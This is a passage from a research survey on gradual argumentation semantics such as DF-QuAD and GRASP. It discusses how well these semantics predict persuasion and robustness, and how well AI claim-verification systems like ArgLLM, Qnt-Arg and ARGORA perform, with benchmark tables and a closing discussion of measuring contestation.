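There is only weak evidence here that learning helps, and none that DF-QuAD predicts persuasion. Its way of aggregating was among the candidates, but none of the top-ranked rules for predicting a move used it. The best learned rule compared the strongest supporter with the strongest attacker. With 90 test cases, I wouldn't read much into that ranking. The graphs were also noisy, because the model's arrows agreed only moderately with those of two experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

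The set-up shows a more basic problem with reading DF-QuAD's scores as persuasiveness. Pireaud and colleagues start from each participant's own opinion, so their predictions can differ for two people who hear the same debate, whereas a debate graph with a single set of base scores gives everyone the same number.

### Reasonable acceptance

A strength score could describe how far a careful reader ought to accept a claim even if it fails to predict how far people do accept it, because bad arguments also persuade people. An experiment can show where attentive readers depart from a formal principle and whether they have a good reason to, but it cannot establish what people ought to accept.

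Polberg and Hunter recruited 69 people online to judge dialogues about flu vaccination. All had passed tests of language, attention and comprehension. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale. Polberg and Hunter converted these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and checked them against a list of principles.

Most participants respected the principle that one should not believe both a statement and an attack on it. Some of the exceptions look sensible. One participant agreed with both the statement "Hospital staff members do not need to receive flu shots" and the objection that shots would be good for them, explaining that staff should be free to choose. The objection only works as an attack if "do not need to" means "would not benefit from", but this participant had read it as "should not have to".

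A stricter principle, called coherence, requires that belief in a statement and belief in its attacker add up to at most 1. In the first dialogue, participants satisfied it only about half as often as a companion principle that sets a lower limit on belief. DF-QuAD enforces coherence on every claim that has no supporters. If such a claim has an attacker of strength 0.7, its own strength cannot exceed 0.3, whatever its base score.

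Participants were also reluctant to believe a statement fully just because nobody in the dialogue had attacked it, since they brought their own knowledge. Base scores below 1 allow for this. DF-QuAD fits less well with another result. When participants called one statement a good reason for or against another, they usually agreed with it strongly, but quite often they strongly disagreed with it. They seem to have judged whether a statement would be a good reason if true separately from whether it is true. Ordinary DF-QuAD uses one number for both, and only the versions with weights on the arrows can separate them.

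Polberg and Hunter also found that correct information that was new to participants did not always change their beliefs. This is evidence against using the score to predict people's opinions, but not against using it to judge what those opinions should be.

As a standard, however, the score is conditional. Only someone who shares the five base scores, agrees with the arrows and knows of no further argument could reasonably accept the high-street closure to degree 0.70. Even that person has no particular reason to settle on 0.70, because the other published rules give 0.56 to 0.60 from the same inputs, and nothing in the debate shows which rule is reasonable.

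### Robustness to the objections people have made

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) measures only how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not whether it is true or persuasive. It calls an argument *structurally sufficient* if each of its attackers has an attacker in the graph. Objections that nobody has raised don't count. As a yes-or-no test, this is crude. In the museum chain, a ("The museum is open today") passes because c attacks b, and it still passes after d has refuted c.

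GRASP (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation) is a graded version. Let W(i, j) be a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly argument i attacks argument j, and D(k, j) a number for how strongly k defends j. Each round computes a new value for every argument j:

G(j) = (1 + β · Σ D(k, j) · s(k)) / (1 + α · Σ W(i, j) · s(i))

The top line adds up j's defenders and the bottom line its attackers. An argument counts as a defender only if it attacks one of j's attackers. For each chain in which k attacks i and i attacks j, the two attack weights are multiplied, and D(k, j) is the sum of these products. All arguments start at s = 1, and each round moves them a fraction γ of the way to their new values. Misra and colleagues prove that the scores converge to a single solution if α and β are small enough. Their main experiments use α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. These settings are larger than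 the proof allows, but they report that the scores converge in practice.

In the museum chain with full-strength attacks, c keeps a score of 1, b gets 1/2, and a gets 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. a scores higher than c, which is unattacked, because c counts twice in a's favour, once by weakening b and once as a defender. However, in their checks on small artificial graphs, Misra and colleagues treat ranking an attacked argument above an unattacked one as an error.

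For the main test, five language models wrote 7,000 arguments on 50 motions, such as whether to break up dominant technology companies. Some arguments were written independently of one another and others in ten-turn debates. Six other models served as judges. Each ranked the arguments in a debate directly from the text and also scored how strongly each argument attacked every other. GRASP turned these scores into a second ranking. The table shows the average agreement between two judges as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for opposite rankings.

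| How the ranking was made | Independent arguments | Ten-turn debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ranks directly | 0.337 | 0.309 |
| Judge ranks directly, with structural sufficiency explained | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| GRASP on the judge's attack scores | 0.623 | 0.626 |

Two judges who ranked arguments directly disagreed on the order of roughly a third of all pairs, compared with a fifth when they used GRASP. In one debate on stop-and-frisk searches, direct rankings put the same argument anywhere from 5th to 20th, while GRASP put it 1st for five judges and 2nd for the sixth.

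Judges can agree perfectly without being accurate, though, as six judges would if they all ranked arguments by word count. GRASP's rankings come close to sorting the arguments by the total attack on them (the correlation is about −0.96, where −1 would be an exact match). Each total is the sum of 19 or 39 scores, which averages out a judge's random errors and makes the judges agree more, but doesn't remove errors that all six share.

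Some outside evidence suggests that the attack scores are sensible. Misra and colleagues took 152 points from a debating site whose editors had matched each point with a counterpoint. Judges gave the matching counterpoint an average attack score of 0.756, against 0.382 for the other statements on the page. But the matching counterpoint was the strongest attacker for only 23% of the points. The test also covers only single attacks, and nobody has supplied a correct ranking of whole debates to compare GRASP with.

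One of the paper's examples makes me doubt that a high rank always means a strong argument. The motion was to give young people's votes more weight. For all six judges, GRASP ranked the argument that secure blockchain platforms can handle unequal votes among the top three of 40. Direct rankings placed it between 17th and 39th. Misra and colleagues interpret such arguments as getting their importance from their place in the graph. A simpler explanation is that the other arguments hardly attacked it because it has little to do with whether the scheme is fair.

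They also checked whether robustness predicts what people find convincing, using 5,717 online debates in which readers had voted on the sides. The side with the higher total GRASP score won 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between the difference in scores and the margin of votes was −0.009. Always picking the side against the motion would have done better, since it won about 59% of the debates in the full collection. But the attack scores for this test came from an older, smaller language model instead of the six judges, so bad graphs could explain some of the failure. The result is consistent with robustness and persuasiveness being different things, but it isn't strong evidence that they are.

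Robustness is the most defensible of the four readings for DF-QuAD as well, but with a large qualification, because supporters and higher base scores also raise a claim's score. The high-street claim has a score of 0.70 with an objection that somebody partly answered. Claim T in the earlier comparison of semantics also has 0.70, with one modest supporter and no objections.

### Debates that people read only in part

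The interpretations so far take the graph as given, but few people read a long debate to the end. Thieyre and colleagues studied how much partial reading changes strength scores in 2,959 public debates on Kialo, a site where users label each reply as pro or con. They set the base scores from users' votes, then compared the strengths of the root claim and its direct replies after partial reading with their strengths in the whole debate. They tested seven reading orders and three semantics (DF-QuAD, Euler-based and quadratic energy).

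The best reading order under all three semantics was to finish each level before going deeper and to alternate pros with cons. The scores were then fairly accurate after about a third of the arguments. In the typical debate, the central claims were ranked correctly after 17% to 50% of the reading, depending on the semantics. Reading the oldest arguments first worked badly. Under DF-QuAD, the error at first grew as people read more, and it peaked with 11% to 12% of the debate read. At that point, 62% of the arguments added were pros, compared with 54% in the best order. Thieyre and colleagues suspect that whoever opens a debate tends to post supporting arguments first. DF-QuAD was the most sensitive of the three to an unbalanced or unevenly deep start.

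How far down a debate a reader stops matters because the last reply they read has no answer yet. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2021) studied this by labelling comments as accepted or rejected, with unanswered comments counted as justified by default. They found that these unanswered comments greatly influence which others count as justified. In their model of debates where most replies are attacks, the chance that a comment is justified rises and falls from one level to the next.

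DF-QuAD softens these swings when base scores are moderate, but not when they are high. In a chain of attacks where every argument has a base score of 0.9, someone who reads only the first argument gives it a strength of 0.9. Reading its attacker as well lowers that to 0.09, and reading the next three arguments one at a time changes it to 0.82, 0.16 and 0.75.

Finishing the debate doesn't remove the problem, because Thieyre and colleagues measure error against the debate as it stood when they downloaded it, and that version may still lack replies. At least half of the claims in their data have neither an attacker nor a supporter. These claims keep their base scores whether readers looked for an objection and found none or never read the claim.

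## Whether argument scores improve AI verdicts on claims

Several systems turn a claim's strength into a verdict, such as "true" or "false", which researchers can check against known answers. The best systems usually beat a model that answers the question directly, but by a few points at most, and the simplest often do worse than that model. With these systems, a reader can trace the verdict to particular arguments, which may be worth some loss of accuracy if the trace is as informative as it looks.

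### How ArgLLM reaches a verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) introduced ArgLLM, in which a language model writes and rates arguments for and against a claim, and DF-QuAD turns the ratings into a verdict. It needs no training and no outside documents. In one example, the claim is that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. An argument for it is that milk is a traditional remedy, and one against it is that no scientific study has confirmed that it helps.

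The claim gets either a neutral base score of 0.5 or its own rating. Suppose the model rates the remedy argument 0.6, the objection 0.8 and the claim 0.4. The objection's rating is 0.2 higher than the remedy argument's, so the claim's strength is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "false". At depth 2, a second layer brings the graph to seven arguments, including the claim.

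If the claim starts at 0.5, the smaller graph's verdict depends only on the two arguments' ratings. It is "true" if the supporting argument is rated higher than the attacking one, and "false" if it is rated lower or they tie. The arguments matter less if the claim has its own rating. A claim rated 0.8 stays "true" unless the attacker's rating exceeds the supporter's by at least 0.375, and such gaps are probably rare when a model rates nearly every argument 0.8 or 0.9.

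Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, each half true and half false. The sets covered common misconceptions, general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning, and questions from medical exams. They ran seven models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on the medical claims only. For comparison, the same models answered directly, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, or reasoned step by step before answering (*chain-of-thought* prompting). Some version of ArgLLM had the highest accuracy in 6 of the 22 pairings of model and dataset, while chain-of-thought was best or joint best in 13.

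Those models are now several generations old, so the individual figures are mostly out of date. Comparing ArgLLM with the confidence baseline still helps show what the arguments add, because ArgLLM can start from nearly the same number. Averaged over the 22 pairings, ArgLLM with two arguments and a rated claim was 0.3 points more accurate than the model's confidence alone. With the claim fixed at 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, it was 5.4 points less accurate. The arguments were therefore less informative about the answer than the model's immediate opinion, and adding them to that opinion hardly helped.

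### A test on 2,186 debate outcomes

ArgLLM generates the arguments on both sides of a debate. In November 2026, Han and colleagues tested it on debates between real people and compared it with their own system, Qnt-Arg, which builds the graph from the speakers' arguments. The cases come from Reddit, the debating site DebateArt, a Chinese collection called CEDAR, the IQ2 series (where the side that gains more of the live audience wins), the US Supreme Court, and Wikipedia discussions about what to do with an article. Each case has a yes-or-no question about the outcome, such as whether the side in favour won.

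DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off, wrote the arguments and gave the direct answers. Han and colleagues also used a *decision model*, Perplexity Decider, which returns scores for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

| Accuracy (%) | Reddit | DebateArt | CEDAR | IQ2 | Supreme Court | Wikipedia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 498 | 94 | 489 | 105 | 500 | 500 | 2,186 |
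| Direct answer | 68.5 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 74.38 |
| Chain-of-thought | 69.3 | 70.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 97.6 | 75.62 |
| Majority of five answers | 69.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 76.44 |
| Decision model | 70.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 76.99 |
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 87.4 | 65.69 |
| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 64.64 |
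| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 70.9 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 78.41 |

ArgLLM scored almost nine points below direct answering at depth 1 and almost ten below at depth 2. The test put it at somewhat of a disadvantage, since Han and colleagues fixed the root claim's base score at 0.5, which had been the weaker choice in the original experiments. But ArgLLM is also poorly suited to debates, because it prompts for one argument on each side whatever the transcript contains. A debate in which seven speakers favoured deletion and one opposed it therefore produces the same shape of graph as an even split.

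Qnt-Arg differs from ArgLLM in three ways. First, the model writes one argument from each speaker's standpoint and declares whether it supports or attacks the root claim, so the balance of supports and attacks can follow the balance of the debate. At depth 2, it writes another support and another attack per speaker, aimed at first-layer arguments. Second, it rates each argument's validity separately from the validity of the argument's relation to its target, and the second rating becomes the weight on the arrow. Third, the root claim's base score comes from the decision model, which has read the whole transcript.

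### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Han and colleagues removed these features one at a time, keeping the speaker-based arguments.

| Version of Qnt-Arg at depth 2 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 78.41 |
| One joint rating for each argument and its relation | 76.72 |
| Root claim fixed at 0.5 | 74.75 |
| Both changes | 72.37 |

The setup in the last row has the same handicaps as ArgLLM but scores 7.7 points higher, which is good evidence for building the graph from the speakers' arguments. The semantics contributes much less. Counting the speakers' arguments for and against the root claim gave 71.82%, and running DF-QuAD on a two-layer graph with joint ratings improved on that by only about half a point.

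Rating the arrows separately raises the score to 74.75%, about the same as the 74.38% from direct answering. Most of Qnt-Arg's remaining lead comes from the decision model, which scores 76.99% by itself. The graph adds 1.42 points, or 31 of 2,186 cases. Twenty-two of those 31 are Supreme Court cases, where asking DeepSeek five times and taking the majority answer scored higher than Qnt-Arg. With DeepSeek's own direct score as the base score, Qnt-Arg reached only 75.30%.

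Qnt-Arg's gains came mostly where the decision model was unsure. Where that model put a probability of at least 0.8 on one answer, using the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The reported loss of 0.63 points implies about 1,270 such cases. In the other 900 or so, the graph added a net 39 correct answers, or about four points. It would therefore make sense to build a graph only when the direct answer is uncertain, which would also save most of the computation. However, the 0.8 cut-off comes from the same data, so it should be tested on new cases before anyone relies on it.

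In one of the uncertain cases, an IQ2 audience heard a debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The decision model gave a score of 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour had won. Qnt-Arg's graph raised this to 0.526, and the side in favour had won. The graph's second layer included two rebuttals to the effect that emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided voters. Without them, the strength would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong.

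Rebuttals should work this way in an argument graph, but they rarely had this much effect. Adding a second layer raised Qnt-Arg's overall result by two cases (78.32% to 78.41%) and lowered ArgLLM's by about a point. That is disappointing for DF-QuAD, because without a second layer the graph is only a weighted list of pros and cons.

### Calculating the verdict or asking for it

A language model could also read the finished graph and produce the verdict. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the arguments, arrows and ratings that DF-QuAD had used, along with the decision model's score for the root claim. DeepSeek's verdicts were 75.07% accurate, compared with 78.41% for DF-QuAD. Repeating the decision model's answer would have been more accurate, at 76.99%. Given only the text of the arguments, DeepSeek scored 73.92%.

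DeepSeek evidently used the numbers poorly, although a model that reasons at length before answering might do better. The result favours calculating a verdict once the graph exists, but it doesn't show that building the graph was worthwhile, since the decision model worked without it.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to rank the arguments in a debate from the dialogue alone, without the argument graph or any scores. They compared each ranking with the one that QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, computed from the graph. They used 19 short debates from the site Debatepedia, averaging 13 arguments each, and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*.

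With a plain instruction, the average Spearman correlation on the Debatepedia debates was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to 0.46 when the prompt included three worked examples that traced the attacks and supports step by step. With the best prompt, the correlation was 0.43 for the act with 11 arguments but lower for the longer acts, at 0.33 for the one with 39 arguments and 0.28 for the one with 33.

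A low correlation need not mean that the models judged badly. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so QuAD's ranking does not reflect the arguments' content. A model that ranks a silly but unanswered remark near the bottom has a good reason to differ from QuAD. All arguments without replies also tie at 0.5, and a strict ranking cannot reproduce ties. Still, models of that generation clearly did not reproduce QuAD's scores just by reading a debate, so anyone who wants such scores has to build the graph and run the formula.

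### Graphs built from documents

Arguments generated by a model can only repeat information already in the model, including its mistakes. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the graph from retrieved documents, treating each as an argument. A model labels how the documents bear on the claim and on one another, and a gradual semantics computes the claim's strength. Zhu and colleagues report strong accuracy on two fact-checking benchmarks, PubHealth and RAGuard.

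Han and colleagues retested ArgRAG on three other fact-checking datasets, using newer models and the quadratic energy semantics. They compared it with DeepSeek answering directly from the same documents.

| Accuracy with ten documents (%) | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers without documents | 78.56 | 68.00 | 84.00 |
| Model answers from the documents | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
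| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |
| ArgRAG with model-rated documents | 69.02 | 65.83 | 80.50 |

ArgRAG did worse on all three sets than the same model without documents. One likely reason is that it gives every document a base score of 0.5, so a careless headline counts as much as the correction published later. Ratings from a model improved results by only 0.3 to 3.5 points.

Graphs proved more useful when a language model, rather than the formula, gave the final verdict. In Qlt-Arg, another system by Han and colleagues, a decision model rates each document's credibility, and where two documents conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The documents that survive these attacks form the grounded extension. DeepSeek then receives all the documents, their ratings and the list of survivors, and gives the verdict.

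One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. According to an article's headline, it had, but according to the body, vomiting had torn the oesophagus. DeepSeek answered "yes" when given only the documents. The body had a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the grounded extension excluded the headline. Given that information, DeepSeek correctly answered "no".

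On CONFACT with ten documents, the ratings and the list of survivors together raised accuracy from 78.23% to 80.33%. The list alone lowered it to 76.72%, and the ratings alone gave 78.52%. Often the list was uninformative, because every document survived in 73% of CONFACT cases and 94% of DeepFact-Bench cases. Consulting the graph only when it excluded something improved on direct answers from the documents in all six settings, by between 0.17 and 3.08 points. (This rule worked less well on CONFACT than using the graph every time.)

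Retrieval can also help ArgLLM itself. In their forecasting study, Gorur and colleagues added abstracts from *The New York Times* or *The Guardian* to the prompt that asks for arguments. They used 388 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and 2,923 from Good Judgment Open. With either newspaper, the accuracy of one small model, Mistral, rose from 61% to 79% on Metaculus when it used one layer of arguments and the claim's starting score was set at 0.5. On Good Judgment Open, the abstracts sometimes lowered accuracy. With *The New York Times*, Llama 3 fell from 75% to 44% when it rated the claim itself.

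Gorur and colleagues then merged the graphs of two or three such systems. The merged graph often did better than at least one of its members, and merging helped most when the members drew on different sources. Merging could also lower the score. On Good Judgment Open at depth 2, with claims at 0.5, Llama 3 scored 63% and Gemma 2 scored 79%, but their merged graphs scored 50%. They suspect that irrelevant arguments in the second layer were the cause. Their main comparisons are all between argumentative systems, so they show that news and variety can improve an argument graph, but not that the graph forecasts better than a model answering directly from the same news.

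### Several experts and several answers

Questions with more than two possible answers need a graph for each candidate. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses three copies of a model as experts. Each copy proposes an answer, and all three then support and attack the proposals. A coordinating model supplies the base scores, and the program discards near-duplicate arguments. DF-QuAD calculates each answer's strength from its graph, and the program picks the answer with the highest strength.

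Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o-mini on seven benchmarks. They compared it with the same model answering once or taking a majority vote of three answers, with two different prompts.

| Accuracy (%) | Best of four baselines | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 45.9 | 45.5 |
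| MuSR, murder mysteries | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| MuSR, placing objects | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR, assigning teams | 54.8 | 56.4 |

This is the most favourable result for a DF-QuAD system, with a lead of 5.6 points on TruthfulQA. On six of the seven benchmarks, selecting by highest strength instead of highest base score also corrected more errors than it introduced, which suggests that the arguments contributed to the improvement. But the baselines are weak. Jin and colleagues describe the majority vote as matched for computing effort, but it matches only the number of experts, and ARGORA's experts also write and answer arguments. Jin and colleagues also set the randomness of the model's output to zero, which leaves little variation among repeated answers for a vote to use.

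ARGORA also has a safeguard in which a judge assesses the discussion without the graph. The judge's preferred answer can replace the winner if deleting a single arrow from the graph would make that answer win. Across all 2,454 questions, this safeguard changed the number of correct answers by a net two.

Jin and colleagues also describe a case where three small models under ARGORA recognised that a report of a ransomware attack was fabricated, while two much larger models believed it, as did a small model working alone. The case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it involves only one invented report and a system that distrusted every report would also have passed.

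### Better ratings for the arguments

In a graph with two arguments, everything depends on the ratings, and two ratings of 0.8 give DF-QuAD nothing to work with. Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, break such ties by asking a judge model which argument is more persuasive. Every supporter meets every attacker of the same claim, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from wins and losses, turns the results into scores θ that add up to 1. Under this model, argument a beats argument b with probability

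θ(a) / (θ(a) + θ(b))

and the new base score of each argument is the average of its old rating and its θ. Suppose a supporter and an attacker both have 0.8, and the supporter wins their only meeting. Its θ is 1 and the attacker's is 0, so their base scores become 0.9 and 0.4. A claim that started at 0.5 rises to 0.75, whereas ArgLLM would have left it at 0.5.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on the same three kinds of claims as the ArgLLM paper. When one model filled every role, ART beat ArgLLM in 10 of 12 comparisons, so comparing arguments seems to work better than rating them separately. But ART beat the better of direct answering and chain-of-thought in only one of the 12.

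ART looks stronger when a small model writes the arguments and a large one, Llama 3.3 70B, judges them. In that setup, it beat the small model's own answers in 7 of 12 comparisons. But anyone who has the large model can do better by asking it directly.

| Accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B (%) | Medical | Strategy | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 76.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
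| ArgLLM | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| ART | 69.0 | 75.8 | 79.4 |

A second layer again lowered ART's score on the misconceptions, from 80.2% with two arguments on each side in one layer to 63.0% with one on each side in two layers.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that rates the arguments, using DF-QuAD during training as well as for the verdict. Its graphs have one layer with any number of arguments, and the claim starts at 0.5. The verdict is "false" if the claim's final strength is at most 1/3, "true" if it is at least 2/3, and "uncertain" in between. For training, the correct label counts as 0 for "false", 1 for "true" and 0.5 for "uncertain", and the error on each example is the squared difference between the claim's strength and this value. Because DF-QuAD's formulas are differentiable, the program can calculate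 how each base score contributed to the error and adjust the rating model without anyone supplying correct ratings for the arguments.

They also used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards outputs that lead to good results, to train the model that writes the arguments. The reward was highest when the claim's strength fell in the range for the correct verdict.

| Qwen3-8B, three verdicts | 750 claims, accuracy | AVeriTeC, balanced accuracy |
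|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Direct answer, trained by reinforcement | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments with prompted ratings | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Trained writer, prompted ratings | 0.591 | 0.426 |
| Arguments with trained ratings | 0.677 | 0.460 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on true, false and uncertain claims, so always guessing the most common label scores only 0.333. The trained ratings in the last row come from the version that did best on separate validation claims. They improved on prompted ratings by nine points on the first set and five on the second, which puts the system slightly ahead of the best direct model on one set and slightly behind it on the other. Training the argument writer helped much less, and training both was no better than training the ratings alone.

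### Accuracy against transparency

Besides accuracy, Freedman and colleagues argue that ArgLLM lets users check and contest its verdicts. When a model explains its answer by chain-of-thought, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. ArgLLM calculates its verdict from the written arguments and their ratings, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In one of their examples, ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of an objection rated 0.9. If a user spots the fallacy in the objection and lowers its rating to 0.5, the verdict becomes "true".

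This guarantee covers only the calculation. The ratings come from a language model that gives no reasons for them, and the more accurate systems tend to rely more on such numbers for their decisions. Qnt-Arg gains 3.66 points from a score that a decision model gives after reading the whole debate, without explaining it. If that score is 0.9, the attacking force has to exceed the supporting force by more than 0.44 to reverse the verdict. In such a case, most of the arguments a reader studies didn't decide the verdict.

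Trained ratings raise a similar worry. The rating model sees the claim along with each argument, so it could learn to recognise true claims and rate their supporting arguments highly whatever their quality. The results give a hint of this. Freedman and colleagues tested the rating models on sets of arguments written in descending order of quality. Ratings from a plain prompt had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the intended order, while the trained ratings that gave the best verdicts on the 750 claims had 0.709. Two additional training objectives raised the correlation to 0.921, but accuracy on those claims fell from 0.677 to 0.584.

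GPT-4o's results on the medical claims give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in making verdicts transparent. It was right 85% of the time when it answered directly, while ArgLLM with one layer scored 83% when GPT-4o also rated the claim and 74% when the verdict depended only on the arguments. Losing two points seems reasonable for a verdict that a doctor can inspect and correct, but eleven is a lot unless the doctor catches many of the extra mistakes.

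Nobody knows how many mistakes people would catch. The papers on ArgLLM, ARGORA and inference-time argumentation all leave tests with human users to future work. But there is good evidence that people judge better when they see both sides, even without scores. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two AI advisers who argued opposite sides or one who argued for a randomly chosen side.

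Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with one adviser. The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the participant had been right, because about half of those participants gave up the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change in a later version of the study, and debate kept a 4 to 10 point advantage across the two subjects.

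These percentages aren't comparable with those of ArgLLM or Qnt-Arg, because the claims, models and judges all differ. The study does show that opposing arguments can help a human judge who reads them and asks questions. But the participants' confidence remained a problem. Their Brier score after a debate was 0.231, where lower is better and always saying "50% sure" would score 0.25. A strength score might help by showing a judge that the case is closer than it feels, or it might give false precision to a weak argument. Testing this would require a third group of participants who see the same debate with its graph and scores.

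Until somebody runs that experiment, the choice depends mainly on whether a person will check the verdict. A service that labels thousands of claims without human review has little reason to use DF-QuAD, since direct answering costs less to run and is usually about as accurate or better. A graph is more useful to a court clerk or a doctor who has to justify each decision, particularly in the uncertain cases where the gains from Qnt-Arg came.

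## Why a strong claim can still be contested

Anyone who checks a claim's score before acting on it will want to know how much serious argument there is against the claim, but DF-QuAD's strength doesn't show this. A score of 0.70 can belong to a claim that survived a good objection or to one that nobody has challenged.

*Contestation* is the degree to which a claim has substantial argument on both sides. It differs from ignorance, which is a lack of argument. If a town publishes its high-street proposal and nobody responds, the claim keeps its base score of 0.5 because nobody has argued for or against it, rather than because the two sides are evenly matched.

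Contestation also differs from disagreement between participants. Two neighbours can disagree about the closure without giving reasons, and the members of a committee can hear strong arguments on both sides and all agree that the question is too close to call. *Contestability* is a separate concept, meaning a person's ability to challenge a system's output and have it change. A doctor can contest ArgEval's score for a treatment by editing a base score, even if no other doctor has doubts about the treatment.

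DF-QuAD does not define a measure of contestation. It calculates the supporting force v⁺ and the attacking force v⁻, which such a measure would start from, but the final score depends only on the base score and the difference between the two forces.

### Equal scores from different debates

The table shows the strength DF-QuAD assigns to each of seven claims, along with two simple measures of how contested each claim is. Both measures are illustrative and don't come from the DF-QuAD literature.

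| Debate about the claim | Base score τ | v⁺ | v⁻ | Strength σ | Smaller force | Product of forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has argued | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak arguments on both sides | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Strong arguments on both sides | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Strong support, a fair objection | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Modest support, no objection | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
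| Plausible claim, strong arguments on both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| High-street closure | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

DF-QuAD leaves a claim with a base score of 0.5 at 0.5 whether it has no arguments for or against it, two equally weak sides or two equally strong ones. Other semantics also fail to distinguish these cases if they satisfy the balance principle, since equally strong sides then always leave the base score unchanged.

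A strength near 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a claim is controversial. Cunningham and colleagues describe provisions of a European Parliament resolution with strengths of about 0.5 as contested, but a provision that nobody had mentioned would also score 0.50. Of the seven provisions they list from one debate, four have a strength of 0.50 to two decimal places. Each of their debates contains over a hundred arguments, so there probably was plenty to say on both sides.

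Treating scores near 0.5 as contested also misses disputes. A claim with a base score of 0.9 and attacking and supporting forces of 0.9 each stays at 0.9 and looks settled, although the attack alone would have reduced it to 0.09. Closeness to 0.5 is therefore a poor measure of contestation, because it mostly reflects the base score and whether one side is stronger.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a *pro-con ratio*, the share of a claim's arguments that favour it, directly or indirectly. In the high-street debate, S1, S2 and R1 favour the closure and A1 opposes it, so the ratio is 0.75. The ratio is undefined when there are no arguments, which distinguishes that case from a tie. However, it is 0.5 whether each side has one argument or a hundred, regardless of how good they are.

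### Measuring argument on both sides

A published measure that comes closer was designed for public consultations. Konat, Lawrence and colleagues, in *A Corpus of Argument Networks*, studied 209 comments from a website where Americans discuss proposed federal regulations, in this case on the rights of airline passengers. They drew the comments as graphs and defined a claim's *divisiveness* as

D₁ = number of supports × number of conflicts

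One study scores how contested a claim is, and the score is zero unless the claim has both supports and conflicts. The study reports 38 claims with a score above zero in a collection of 1,657 text segments, and 20 of those had just one support and one conflict. A second measure, for a pair of conflicting claims, multiplies the number of supports for one by the number for the other. The annotators also marked rephrasings, so repeating a reason doesn't add a support. A later article, *Using argumentative structure to interpret debates in online deliberative democracy and erulemaking* (2017), reports that argument-mining software was accurate enough to find divisive issues automatically.

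D₁ multiplies the number of supports by the number of conflicts, so a lopsided debate can score the same as an even one. A call to ban peanuts on planes had four supports and one conflict, and a call for extra protection for minors had two of each, so both score 4. D₁ also doesn't account for the quality of the arguments, so a weak objection counts as much as a strong one.

Multiplying the forces instead of the counts fixes the second problem but not the first. Forces of 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.45, while forces of 0.65 and 0.65 have a product of only 0.42, even though the second debate is evenly matched and neither side is as weak as 0.5. Using the smaller force instead gives 0.5 for the first debate and 0.65 for the second, so the second ranks as more contested. This fits the definition better because a claim has substantial argument on both sides only to the extent that the weaker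 side's argument is substantial.

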